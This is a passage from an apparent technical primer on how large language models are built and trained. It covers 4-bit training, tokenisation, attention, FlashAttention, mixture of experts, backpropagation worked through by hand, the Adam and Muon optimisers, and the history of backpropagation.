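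- **Spreading out large values.** If one number in a block is much larger than the others, the shared scale has to suit that number, and the rest may round to zero. When computing the gradients for the weights, the software first multiplies both inputs by a matrix that spreads large values over 16 numbers. The two transformations cancel out in the dot product, so without rounding the result would be the same.
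- **Scaling weights in squares.** Backpropagation uses each weight matrix again with its rows and columns exchanged. If each scale covered 16 weights in a row, the same weight could round to different values in the two directions. Giving each 16-by-16 square a single scale prevents this.

For most of the run, the 4-bit model's loss on unseen text was less than 1% above the FP8 model's. The gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when the software was making smaller changes to the weights. The two models did about equally well on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was somewhat worse at programming, 56.67% to 59.52%, which the researchers suspect could be noise. They ran these tests in BF16, so the scores are little evidence of how well the model would work with 4-bit numbers during use.

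Most of the remaining gap came from rounding in the forward pass. Switching the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, and only about 6% of the run's total computation used the higher precision.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares NVIDIA's method with newer ones and combines the best parts into a method called Mosaic. Mosaic replaces stochastic rounding with a technique that also keeps the gradients correct on average but causes smaller errors. For the remaining 4-bit numbers, it tries two scales for each block and keeps the better one. The researchers tested Mosaic on a model with 8 billion weights and on a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion, of which roughly 3 billion are active for each token.

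| Training run | Tokens | Compared with | Final loss gap | Kept in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*: 12 billion weights | 10 trillion | FP8 | slightly above 1.5% | 16% of linear layers |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*: 8 billion weights | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% | about 15% of the model |
| Agrusa and colleagues: 8 billion weights | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% | last 15% of the network |
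| Agrusa and colleagues: 30 billion weights, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% | last 15% of the network |

Mosaic reduced the gap by 0.24 percentage points for the 8-billion-weight model and by 0.36 for the mixture-of-experts model. These improvements are small but probably real, because three repeated runs of NVIDIA's method differed by no more than about 0.06%. Lower loss did not clearly lead to better test scores, though, since most of the score differences between the two methods were within the noise. Agrusa and colleagues report no test scores for the BF16 models.

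Training also still needed some higher precision, even with better rounding. When Agrusa and colleagues used NVFP4 for all the linear layers of the 8-billion-weight model, training with Mosaic diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, which a shorter test would have missed. The ranking of the methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and some of the weaker methods looked best at first. The researchers don't claim that their results will hold for larger commercial models, which companies train on many trillions of tokens.

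## How are the operations arranged into a language model?

An image classifier and a language model can run on the same chips and kernels. They differ in architecture, meaning which operations the network performs, in what order and at what sizes. Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer is made of blocks, each with an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

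### From text to tokens

Most models read text in pieces between single letters and whole words in size. Single letters would make the sequences very long, and a vocabulary of only whole words would have no entry for a new name or a misspelling. Developers usually choose the pieces by byte-pair merging. A program starts with single characters, then repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text and makes that pair a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

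Suppose the sample consists of the words "can", "ran" and "ranch".

1. The pieces are c-a-n, r-a-n and r-a-n-c-h. The pair a-n occurs three times, more often than any other, so "an" becomes a token.
2. The pieces are now c-an, r-an and r-an-c-h. The pair r-an occurs twice, so "ran" becomes a token.

The three words now take six tokens instead of eleven. To split a new word, the software applies the same merges in the same order, so "branch" becomes b-ran-c-h.

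Many real tokenisers start from the 256 possible values of a byte, which lets them represent any text in any script. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and a marker for the end of a text. A larger vocabulary shortens the sequences but requires larger tables at the network's input and output. Developers fix the merges before they train the network. The network then receives token numbers instead of letters, which causes some of its spelling mistakes.

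### The running vector

The network first looks up each token's number in the embedding table, which has one row of weights per token. In GPT-3, each row has 12,288 weights, and the whole table has about 618 million. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so GPT-3 also adds a learned vector for each of its 2,048 possible positions. Many newer models put the position information into the attention step instead.

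From here on, each token has a running vector of fixed width, which researchers call the residual stream. A block changes it in two steps:

x becomes x + attention(normalised x)

x becomes x + feed-forward(normalised x)

Each part reads a copy of the vector and adds its result to the original. After GPT-3's 96 blocks, a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and 192 results, two from each block. A late block can therefore use what an early block added, unless other additions have cancelled it out.

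The sum can grow as blocks add to it, so each part normalises its copy before using it. A common method divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For (1, 2), the divisor is √2.5, or about 1.58, and the result is about (0.63, 1.26). The vector (10, 20) gives the same result. The network then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. GPT-3 uses an older method that first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry.

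### Attention

The attention part multiplies each token's normalised vector by three weight matrices. The results are the token's query, its key and its value. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes to the first. In the notation of Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, the calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

- Q, K and V are matrices that contain the queries, keys and values, with one row per token.
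- Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns exchanged. QKᵀ is then a table of scores, the dot products of every query with every key.
- d is the length of one query or key, which is 128 in GPT-3.
- The softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that sum to one. Researchers usually call these shares attention weights, although they are activations.
- Multiplying by V gives each token an average of the values, weighted by its shares.

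Dividing by √d keeps the scores from spreading so far apart that one token gets nearly all the weight. If the entries of the queries and keys were random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the dot products would have a standard deviation of √d, or about 11.3 when d is 128. A difference of 11.3 between two scores would make one token's share about 80,000 times as large as the other's. After the division, a typical difference is about 1.

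Take the three tokens "The", "river" and "bank", with queries and keys of length two. Suppose the query for "bank" is (1, 1).

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with the query | Divided by √2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, -1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.140 |
| river | (2, 0) | (2, 4) | 2 | 1.414 | 0.576 |
| bank | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.707 | 0.284 |

The weighted average of the values is about (1.292, 2.872). More than half of the weight is on "river", so information about the river could reach the vector for "bank" and separate the riverside meaning from the financial one. If the running vector for "bank" was (-0.292, -0.872) before this step, adding the average makes it (1, 2).

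Language models use causal attention, in which a token receives nothing from later tokens, so the shares for "river" would cover only "The" and "river". The software sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, and the exponential in the softmax turns them into shares of zero.

A block runs many such calculations side by side, each with its own, smaller matrices. These are its attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 heads per block, and their outputs of 128 numbers each fill the width of 12,288. A fourth matrix mixes the joined outputs before the block adds them to the running vector. (The example with "bank" left out this matrix and the normalisation.)

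### The feed-forward part and the logits

The feed-forward part multiplies a token's normalised vector by a matrix that makes it wider, usually by a factor of four. It then applies an activation function and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original width. In GPT-3 the vector goes from 12,288 numbers to 49,152 and back. Each block applies its same two matrices to every token separately.

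After the last block, the network normalises the running vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. Each token's logit is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's row. GPT-3 reuses its embedding table as the output matrix.

The small network from the earlier sections is a shortened version of these last steps. Given the vector (1, 2) for "bank", it assigns three candidate next tokens probabilities of about 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. After ReLU, a real transformer would also multiply by a second feed-forward matrix and add the result to the running vector before applying the output matrix U.

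### Counting the weights

From here on, d is the width of the running vector instead of the length of one query. Across all the heads, the query matrices have d² weights in total, as do the key matrices and the value matrices. The matrix that mixes the heads' outputs has another d², so attention has 4d² weights. The two feed-forward matrices have 4d² each. A block of the standard design therefore has 12d² weights, two-thirds of them in the feed-forward part.

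With GPT-3's width of 12,288, this comes to 1.81 billion parameters per block and about 174 billion for all 96 blocks. The embedding and position tables add 0.64 billion. The total rounds to OpenAI's published figure of 175 billion, and the biases and normalisation weights are too few to change that.

Newer models divide their weights differently between the attention and feed-forward parts. In Llama 3 8B, every four query heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the attention matrices from 4d² to 2.5d² weights. The feed-forward part has three matrices instead of two, with 10.5d² weights in total. With a width d of 4,096, the 32 blocks of 13d² weights each have 7.0 billion weights altogether. Separate tables for the start and end of the network, each covering 128,256 tokens, bring the total to 8.0 billion.

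### Mixture of experts

In all the models counted so far, every token passes through every weight matrix. In a mixture-of-experts model, experts replace the feed-forward part in many or all of the blocks. Multiplying the token's vector by a small extra matrix, called a router, produces a score for each expert. The software runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. The chosen experts can differ between tokens and between blocks. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, because training sets the router's weights along with all the others.

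Mistral Small 4, a model from the French AI company Mistral, has 128 experts, of which 4 are active for each token. The larger Mistral Large 4 has one trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral published the weights in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At two operations per active weight, Large 4 needs about 98 billion operations per token, compared with 2 trillion if it used all its weights.

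Using only a few experts per token reduces arithmetic but not storage. Any token might need any expert, so the serving computers have to hold the whole model, which takes up two terabytes with 16-bit weights. Batching also helps less, because each expert processes only part of the batch. With 4 of 128 experts active, each expert receives on average one token in 32. In the earlier calculation, a batch of 232 vectors was enough to keep a Rubin GPU's arithmetic units busy, but here it would give each expert only about seven. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle, so developers usually add a way to balance the load during training.

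### Attention without the full table of scores

The table QKᵀ has one entry for every pair of tokens. A text of 32,768 tokens produces about 1.07 billion scores per head in each block, which take up 2.1 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A simple program writes this table to the GPU's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the shares, and reads those back to multiply them by V. Chen and colleagues explain that this memory traffic limits the speed on long texts.

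FlashAttention, a family of kernels, avoids storing the table by working in tiles, like the matrix kernels described earlier. The softmax makes this difficult because it requires the sum over a whole row before any share can be finished. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running sum of the exponentials and a running total of the values weighted by them, and divides the total by the sum at the end. It also subtracts the largest score so far from every score, because the exponential of 89 is too large for FP32. The subtraction doesn't affect the shares, which depend only on the differences between scores.

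With tiles of a single key, the row for "bank" goes as follows:

1. "The" has a score of 0, which is the largest so far. The sum is 1 and the total is its value, (1, 0).
2. "river" has a score of 1.414, a new maximum. The kernel multiplies the old sum and total by exp(0 - 1.414) = 0.243 to match, then adds 1 to the sum and (2, 4) to the total. They are now 1.243 and (2.243, 4).
3. "bank" has a score of 0.707, so its exponential is exp(0.707 - 1.414) = 0.493. The sum becomes 1.736 and the total (2.243, 4.986).

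Dividing the total by the sum gives (1.292, 2.872), as before. Apart from rounding, FlashAttention computes the same function as the simple program. It still computes every score, so the arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length, but it never stores more than a few tiles.

Once memory traffic is under control, the time spent computing exponentials becomes a problem. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) cites a model of how long each operation takes on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin. For a tile of 256 queries and 128 keys, each 128 numbers long, the two matrix products take 8.4 million multiply-and-add steps and the softmax takes 32,768 exponentials. In the model, each of these two jobs takes 2,048 clock cycles. Attention therefore takes about twice as long unless the kernel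 does both at once, computing exponentials for one tile while the tensor cores multiply another. The later B300 computes exponentials twice as fast, which reduces their time to 1,024 cycles.

Kernel programmers have also tried to speed up the softmax itself. Stashuk and colleagues subtract a fixed number instead of the running maximum, which removes the corrections in step 2, and approximate the exponentials with faster instructions. Their kernels were on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 over 24 test cases. The largest gain, 13.0%, was in the forward pass without causal masking, but language models use causal masking. With it, the forward pass was 1.5% slower and the backward pass 8.0% faster, so a language model would benefit mainly in training.

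Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, tried 4-bit numbers throughout attention. These speed up the matrix products but not the exponentials, so Hu's kernel skips the accurate exponential and maps each score directly to one of the eight non-negative 4-bit values. It ran up to 2.13 times as fast as a 16-bit kernel, again without causal masking. In training, every run that used 4-bit shares and values diverged.

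Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA left the work to a coding agent based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In seven days, the agent produced 40 successive versions of an attention kernel. With causal masking, the final version was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4% to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library. Experts had spent months on each of those, but the agent had FlashAttention-4's source code to start from. The researchers also measured the final kernel on the same cases that had guided the search, which could overstate its speed. After the agent worked for another 30 minutes, the kernel's speed carried over to the design in which query heads share keys and values.

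### What the architecture allows and what it leaves to training

Attention lets every token draw directly on every earlier token. Older recurrent networks read one token at a time and updated a summary, so information from the start of a text had to survive every later update. In a transformer, the same weights can also process different texts differently, because the attention shares depend on the input. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, gives the example of few-shot prompting with GPT-3. A user puts a few solved examples of a task in the prompt, and the model can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights.

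The other advantage is in training. Fleuret points out that predicting each token of a text in a separate run would repeat most of the computation. A causal network avoids this because its prediction at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It can process a 1,000-token training text once and predict the next token at every position without using that token in the prediction. An older recurrent network has to finish one token before it can start the next, which leaves much of a GPU idle. The advantage disappears when a model writes new text, because it has to generate each token before it can process it.

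The number of blocks also limits how much a forward pass can do. In GPT-3, every token passes through 96 blocks, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long calculation. To take more steps, the model has to generate more tokens.

The architecture contains no grammar or facts. It specifies that a head compares queries with keys, but the weights determine whether "bank" draws on "river", on the first word of the text or on nothing useful. The weights also determine what the feed-forward part computes and how the router chooses. Before training, the weights are random, so the shares follow no useful pattern and the logits are close to noise.

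### Models with less attention

For each token, the weight matrices in a standard block take 24d² operations, two per weight, where d is the model's width. Comparing the token with N positions and averaging their values takes another 4Nd, which equals the first amount when N is 6d. For GPT-3, that would be 73,728 tokens. It can handle only 2,048, so the comparisons and averages added little arithmetic. Mistral lists a maximum of one million tokens for Large 4. In a standard model with a width of 4,096, the last token of a text that long would need about 40 times as much arithmetic for the comparisons and averages as for the weight matrices.

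Some developers therefore replace part of the attention with methods closer to recurrent networks. Mamba-2, for example, keeps a state of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text is. Unlike the older recurrent networks, it can also process a whole training text in parallel. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model from the 4-bit training experiment has 28 Mamba-2 parts and six attention parts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) use a related method, Gated DeltaNet, in three of every four blocks and attention in the fourth.

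A fixed-size state can't keep every detail of a long text, while attention can still reach each token separately. Singh finds only limited evidence that Mamba can retrieve exact details from far back in a text, which is a reason to keep some attention. How much attention a model needs is an open question, and one direction Singh lists for future research is letting the network choose between the two methods for each input.

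## How does backpropagation decide how to change each weight?

Training software starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step, it runs a forward pass on some text and computes the loss, which measures how bad the predictions were. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss depends on each weight, and a separate rule, called the optimiser, uses the result to change every weight slightly.

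### Loss and gradient

For a language model, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. When there are many tokens, the software averages their losses.

With the input (1, 2), the small network gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. If token 1 is correct, the loss is -log 0.422 = 0.862. The exponential of the loss, called the perplexity, is 2.37, so the loss is about the same as if the probability were spread evenly over 2.37 tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over Llama 3's 128,256 tokens has a loss of 11.8.

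Fleuret explains that an error rate, which counts wrong guesses, is no use here because it has no informative gradient. A tiny change to a weight rarely changes which token has the highest score, so the count usually stays the same, while the log probability nearly always changes a little.

The gradient has one rate of change for each weight, so the small network's gradient has ten numbers, four for W and six for U. The number for the weight 0.25 in the first row of W is -1.155, so raising this weight by 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.0116. When a forward pass uses 0.26 instead of 0.25, the loss falls from 0.8620 to 0.8505, close to the predicted drop.

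Testing every weight in this way would give the whole gradient in 11 forward passes, one with the original weights and one for each of the ten changes. For a model with 100 billion weights, a single training step would take 100 billion and one forward passes. *backstory of backpropagation*, an essay based largely on interviews with the researchers involved, describes an unpublished machine by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that estimated one rate at a time by brute-force changes and failed to learn. Backpropagation gets all the rates from one forward pass and one backward pass.

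### The chain rule

The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of a weight on the loss by multiplying the effects of the steps in between. We can draw the calculation as a graph in which each number has arrows to the numbers that depend on it. In the small network, the arrows lead from the weight 0.25 to the first hidden value, then to the first logit and then to the loss.

- The network multiplies this weight by the input 2, so the hidden value rises twice as fast as the weight.
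- The hidden value is positive, so ReLU leaves it alone, for a factor of 1.
- The matrix U multiplies it by 1 to get the first logit, for another factor of 1.
- The loss changes by -0.578 for each unit of the first logit.

The product is 2 × 1 × 1 × -0.578, or -1.155 before rounding.

The last factor comes from the formula for softmax. With logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ and token 1 as the target, the loss is

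log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)) - z₁.

The rate at which the first term changes with a logit is that logit's exponential divided by the sum of all three exponentials, which is the token's probability. The second term subtracts 1 from this rate for the target's logit only. The gradient for the logits is therefore (0.422 - 1, 0.422, 0.155), or (-0.578, 0.422, 0.155). Raising the target's logit lowers the loss, and raising another token's logit increases it at a rate equal to that token's probability.

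If a number affects the loss along several paths, the chain rule adds up their contributions. In a large network, each extra matrix multiplies the number of paths by thousands, so there are too many to trace one by one. Backpropagation instead starts at the loss and works back, computing for each activation a single rate that includes every path from there to the loss. All the weights that feed into an activation use the same rate. In the small network, the rate for the first hidden value is -0.578, and multiplying it by the inputs 1 and 2 gives the gradients for both weights in the first row of W.

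Sweeping backwards takes little computation because the loss is one number. The software needs only one rate per activation, however many weights there are, whereas going forwards it would have to track how every activation depends on each of the ten weights. The forward direction would be better for a program with one input and a million outputs.

Multiplying so many rates together can make the gradient far too small or far too large in a deep network. If each of 96 blocks scaled the gradient by 0.8, only about one two-billionth of it would reach the start, and if each scaled it by 1.2, it would grow about 40 million times. According to *DL Primer*, engineers can mistake these problems for system faults, because the loss jumps around or the run appears to hang. In a transformer, each part adds its result to the running vector, so the gradient also has a direct path back through the additions,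 each of which multiplies it by 1. The gradient can still grow too large, so training software often scales down any gradient whose overall size exceeds a threshold.

### One training step by hand

Each operation in the network has its own backward rule. In the table, a stands for the hidden values before ReLU, h for the hidden values after it, z for the logits and p for the probabilities. A g with a subscript is the gradient for the quantity in the subscript. The backward pass runs through the rows from top to bottom, the reverse of the forward pass.

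| Operation | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax and loss | loss = -log p₁ | g_z = p - (1, 0, 0) |
| Second matrix | z = Uh | gradient for U = g_z hᵀ, and g_h = Uᵀg_z |
| ReLU | h = a where a is positive, otherwise 0 | g_a = g_h where a is positive, otherwise 0 |
| First matrix | a = Wx | gradient for W = g_a xᵀ |

The weight in row i and column j of U multiplies hidden value j and adds the result to logit i, so its gradient is the gradient for logit i times hidden value j. The matrix of all these products, g_z hᵀ, is the gradient for U. Both hidden values are 1, so its rows are (-0.578, -0.578), (0.422, 0.422) and (0.155, 0.155).

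Multiplying g_z by U with its rows and columns exchanged gives the gradient for the hidden values, (-0.578, 0.422). ReLU passes both numbers back unchanged because both hidden values were positive. Multiplying each number by the inputs 1 and 2 gives the rows of the gradient for W, (-0.578, -1.155) and (0.422, 0.845).

The simplest optimiser subtracts a fixed fraction of the gradient from the weights. With a fraction of 0.1, the new weights are:

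- W: (0.558, 0.366) and (-1.042, 0.916)
- U: (1.058, 0.058), (-0.042, 0.958) and (-0.016, -0.016)

A new forward pass gives hidden values of about (1.29, 0.79) and logits of about (1.41, 0.70, -0.03). The probability of token 1 has risen from 0.422 to 0.578, and the loss has fallen from 0.862 to 0.548.

The loss fell by 0.314. It would have fallen by 0.363 if the rates had stayed constant during the step. The gradient gives those rates only at the current weights, so it becomes less accurate as the weights move.

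A step that lowers the loss on one example can raise it on another. Suppose the training text also contains the input (2, 1), with token 2 as the correct answer. The step just taken raises the loss on that example from 1.703 to 1.966. If the software instead averages the gradients of the two examples and subtracts the same fraction of that average from the weights, both losses fall, from 0.862 to 0.801 on the first example and from 1.703 to 1.634 on the second.

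Averaging the gradient over the whole training set before every step would take far too long. Fleuret explains that the average over a shuffled batch is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full gradient, and that taking many noisy steps is much more efficient. The batches can still be large. *Dion* (2025), a paper on optimisers, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, which works out to about a million steps.

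### What a training run costs

The backward rules for U and W are matrix multiplications. For a batch, each column of h and g_z corresponds to one token, and one product of the two matrices computes the weight gradients and sums them over the batch. The forward and backward passes can therefore use the same tensor cores and mostly the same kinds of kernel.

For each weight matrix, the forward pass takes one matrix product, and the backward pass takes two of the same size. One gives the gradient for the weights and the other the gradient for the matrix's inputs, which the preceding operations need. (The small network can skip the gradient for x, because nothing comes before it. A language model needs it to train the embedding table.) The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the backward pass takes about four, and the total is

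training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

For a model with 100 billion active weights and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A single Rubin GPU running at its peak rate for 16-bit numbers would need about 95 years. If 10,000 of them averaged 40% of that rate, they would need about nine days. Like the rule for the forward pass, the estimate leaves out the products of activations with each other in attention. It also leaves out failed runs and experiments.

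Training also needs much more memory than inference. The gradient for U depends on h, and the gradient for W depends on x, so the software has to keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them. During inference it can discard most of them at once. (It keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, which later tokens will need.)

In Llama 3 8B, each block produces roughly 70,000 numbers per token that the backward pass could use, including the queries, keys and values and the wide vectors in the feed-forward part. With 32 blocks and two bytes per number, storing them all for a text of 8,192 tokens takes about 37 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's 16-bit weights.

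The alternative, called checkpointing, is to store only certain activations, such as the running vector at the start of each block, and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches them. For the same text, the stored vectors take up about 2.1 gigabytes, and the activations of the block being recomputed take up a little over 1 gigabyte more. Recomputing every block requires an extra forward pass, so training needs about eight operations per weight for each token instead of six.

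### Automatic differentiation

Developers rarely work out these gradients themselves. In PyTorch, they write the forward pass as ordinary code and then call `loss.backward()`. While the forward pass runs, PyTorch records each tensor operation and its inputs. `loss.backward()` goes through this record in reverse, applies each operation's backward rule and adds up the gradients wherever several paths meet.

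Because the framework builds the record as the program runs, the forward pass can contain loops and conditions. A developer can combine existing operations in a new way and get a correct gradient without deriving it by hand. Developers who write a new low-level kernel, such as an optimised attention kernel, still have to write its backward rule. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly zero, so frameworks pick a value for the slope there, normally 0.

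The framework's interface covers the gradient and stops there. Having the gradient doesn't settle how far to move each weight.

### Gradient descent and Adam

The rule from the worked example is gradient descent:

w ← w - ηg

Here w is a weight, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which was 0.1. If the learning rate is too small, training takes too long. If it is too large, the weights jump back and forth across a good solution without settling. Developers usually raise the rate at the start, then lower it over the rest of the run.

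Gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight, although the gradients of different weights can differ enormously in size. Adam, which Fleuret calls the most popular variation, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 - β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 - β₂)g²

w ← w - ηm / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1 and determine how quickly the influence of old gradients on the averages fades. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero, so in the first step m is g and √v is the size of g. All ten weights in the small network would therefore move by almost exactly η in that step, although their gradients range in size from 0.155 to 1.155.

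In later steps, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign still moves by about η each step, even if the gradient is tiny. If the gradient keeps switching between 1 and -1, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. Most developers use a version called AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

### Muon

Adam treats a weight matrix as a long list of separate numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats it as a matrix. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives its rule, in which G is the gradient for a whole weight matrix W:

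M ← βM + G

W ← W - ηO, where O is M after orthogonalisation

If M has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), it turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), a stretch by a factor of 3, and leaves (1, -1) unchanged, a factor of 1. Orthogonalisation keeps these directions and sets both factors to 1, which gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adam's first step would instead give all four entries the same size, so both rows would be (1, 1). That matrix stretches (1, 1) by 2 and turns (1, -1) into zero, so the weaker direction disappears from the update.

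Computing the stretching factors exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix products. In the simplest version, the software scales M down to a matrix X and repeatedly replaces X with 1.5X - 0.5XXᵀX. If the scaling divides the example by √10, the factors start at 0.949 and 0.316. The smaller one then rises to 0.459, 0.640, 0.829, 0.958 and 0.997, while the larger one gets to 0.996 in the first step.

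Muon stores one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. It works only on matrices, and developers normally use AdamW for the embedding table and other special weights. Optax, an optimiser library, includes Muon with an optional scaling factor that makes its updates about as large as AdamW's.

### Evidence on Muon at scale

In 2025 it was unclear whether Muon would require too much computation for the largest models. Its usual procedure takes about five rounds of three matrix products each, or 30d³ operations for a matrix of width d. The forward and backward passes take 6d² operations per token for the same matrix, so with a batch of B tokens, the overhead is 5d/B. For Llama 3 405B, with a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, the overhead is 0.5%.

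*Dion* objected that this assumes no repeated work. Training at that scale splits each matrix over many GPUs, and in the implementation available at the time, many of them had to orthogonalise the same matrix. The paper estimated that this would take about 24 seconds per step, and no implementation had yet validated the proposals for dividing the work better.

Companies have since trained larger models with Muon. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI added weight decay to Muon, adjusted the size of its updates, and used it in 2025 to train a model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot then used a modified version for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other models trained with Muon. According to Xin's *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), Microsoft used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion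 weights.

These models show that Muon works at a very large scale, but not how AdamW would have done in its place. Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared the optimisers directly in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained models with up to 72 billion weights, of which 8 billion were active, on subsets of one and three trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP both consistently did better than AdamW. SOAP rotates the gradient into a more suitable set of directions, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. It did slightly better than Muon but needs much more memory.

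The advantage mattered most with very large batches, which let a developer use more GPUs at once. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, models trained with Muon and SOAP still learned as much from each token, while models trained with AdamW learned less. Khona and colleagues also dealt with the repeated work by distributing whole weight matrices among the GPUs, so that each GPU could compute its own updates.

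It is harder to say how large the saving is. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* cites a 2025 result that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. Such figures depend heavily on how carefully the researchers tuned the older method. Xin demonstrated this with a variant of Muon that changes its weight decay during training. When both versions used the same settings, the variant appeared to reduce computation by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned each version separately, the factor was 1.03. The models were tiny, with at most 15 million active weights, and the advantage remaining after tuning grew with model size. Xin did not compare Muon with AdamW, so the result doesn't refute the twofold figure, but it is a good reason to doubt any single number obtained with shared settings. Khona and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the typical size of the updates across optimisers. This is fairer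 than using one learning rate for all of them, but it is not the same as tuning each fully.

There is also some evidence that Muon's advantage is not constant. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon usually makes fast progress early in training and slows down later. Lowering the learning rate improves late progress but slows early progress. The language-model experiments behind this finding used the works of Shakespeare, a very small dataset, so the finding may not apply to training on trillions of tokens. Muon also needs fewer steps than AdamW, but each step takes longer, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* shows that the extra time grows rapidly with model size. It presents a faster version of the iteration, intended to reduce that time.

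### Who invented backpropagation

The mathematics of backpropagation is older than its use in neural networks. Control theorists derived the basics from the chain rule in the early 1960s to work out how small changes to a control would affect a whole trajectory. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber credits Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis with the first explicit and efficient version for arbitrary networks of operations. The thesis, written in Finnish, was about how rounding errors build up in long calculations and didn't mention neural networks.

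Paul Werbos developed backpropagation for neural networks around 1971. His committee at Harvard wouldn't accept it as a thesis topic, so he applied it to a model for forecasting nationalism and got his doctorate in 1974. He didn't manage to publish the neural-network version properly until about 1982. David Rumelhart arrived at the method independently that year, and in 1986 he, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known with a paper in *Nature*. *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (Cai and Yuan, 2020) reports that Hinton has said he didn't invent it.

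Linnainmaa has the strongest claim to the general algorithm, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did most to spread it and show what networks could learn with it. *backstory of backpropagation* prefers Werbos as the originator, because he found the method early and influenced later neural-network research. One reason for the delay, according to the essay, is that most early researchers used artificial neurons that switched abruptly between 0 and 1, as they believed real neurons did. The slope of such a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so there was no gradient to send back.

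### What the method guarantees

If the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss on the batch that produced it. This follows from calculus and, apart from rounding, holds for any network built from smooth operations, but only for that batch and that step. Adam and Muon also mix in older gradients, so an individual step can raise the loss.

The method doesn't guarantee the best possible weights. *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz*, for instance, proves that Muon converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but this could be a minimum that is worse than another one far away. When Rumelhart told Hinton about backpropagation in 1982, Hinton objected that it would get stuck in such places. Fleuret writes that in practice the method works far better than one might expect, because of the number of weights, the design of the models and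 the randomness of the data. This conclusion comes from experience with networks that people have already trained, and isn't proven to hold for new ones.

In the small network, the gradient for a weight can be zero even when a larger change to that weight would help. For the input (2, 1), the second hidden value is -1 before ReLU turns it into 0. If token 2 is correct, raising this value well above zero would help. But a tiny change leaves it negative, so the gradient for the whole second row of W is zero, and an optimiser using only this example would never change that row.

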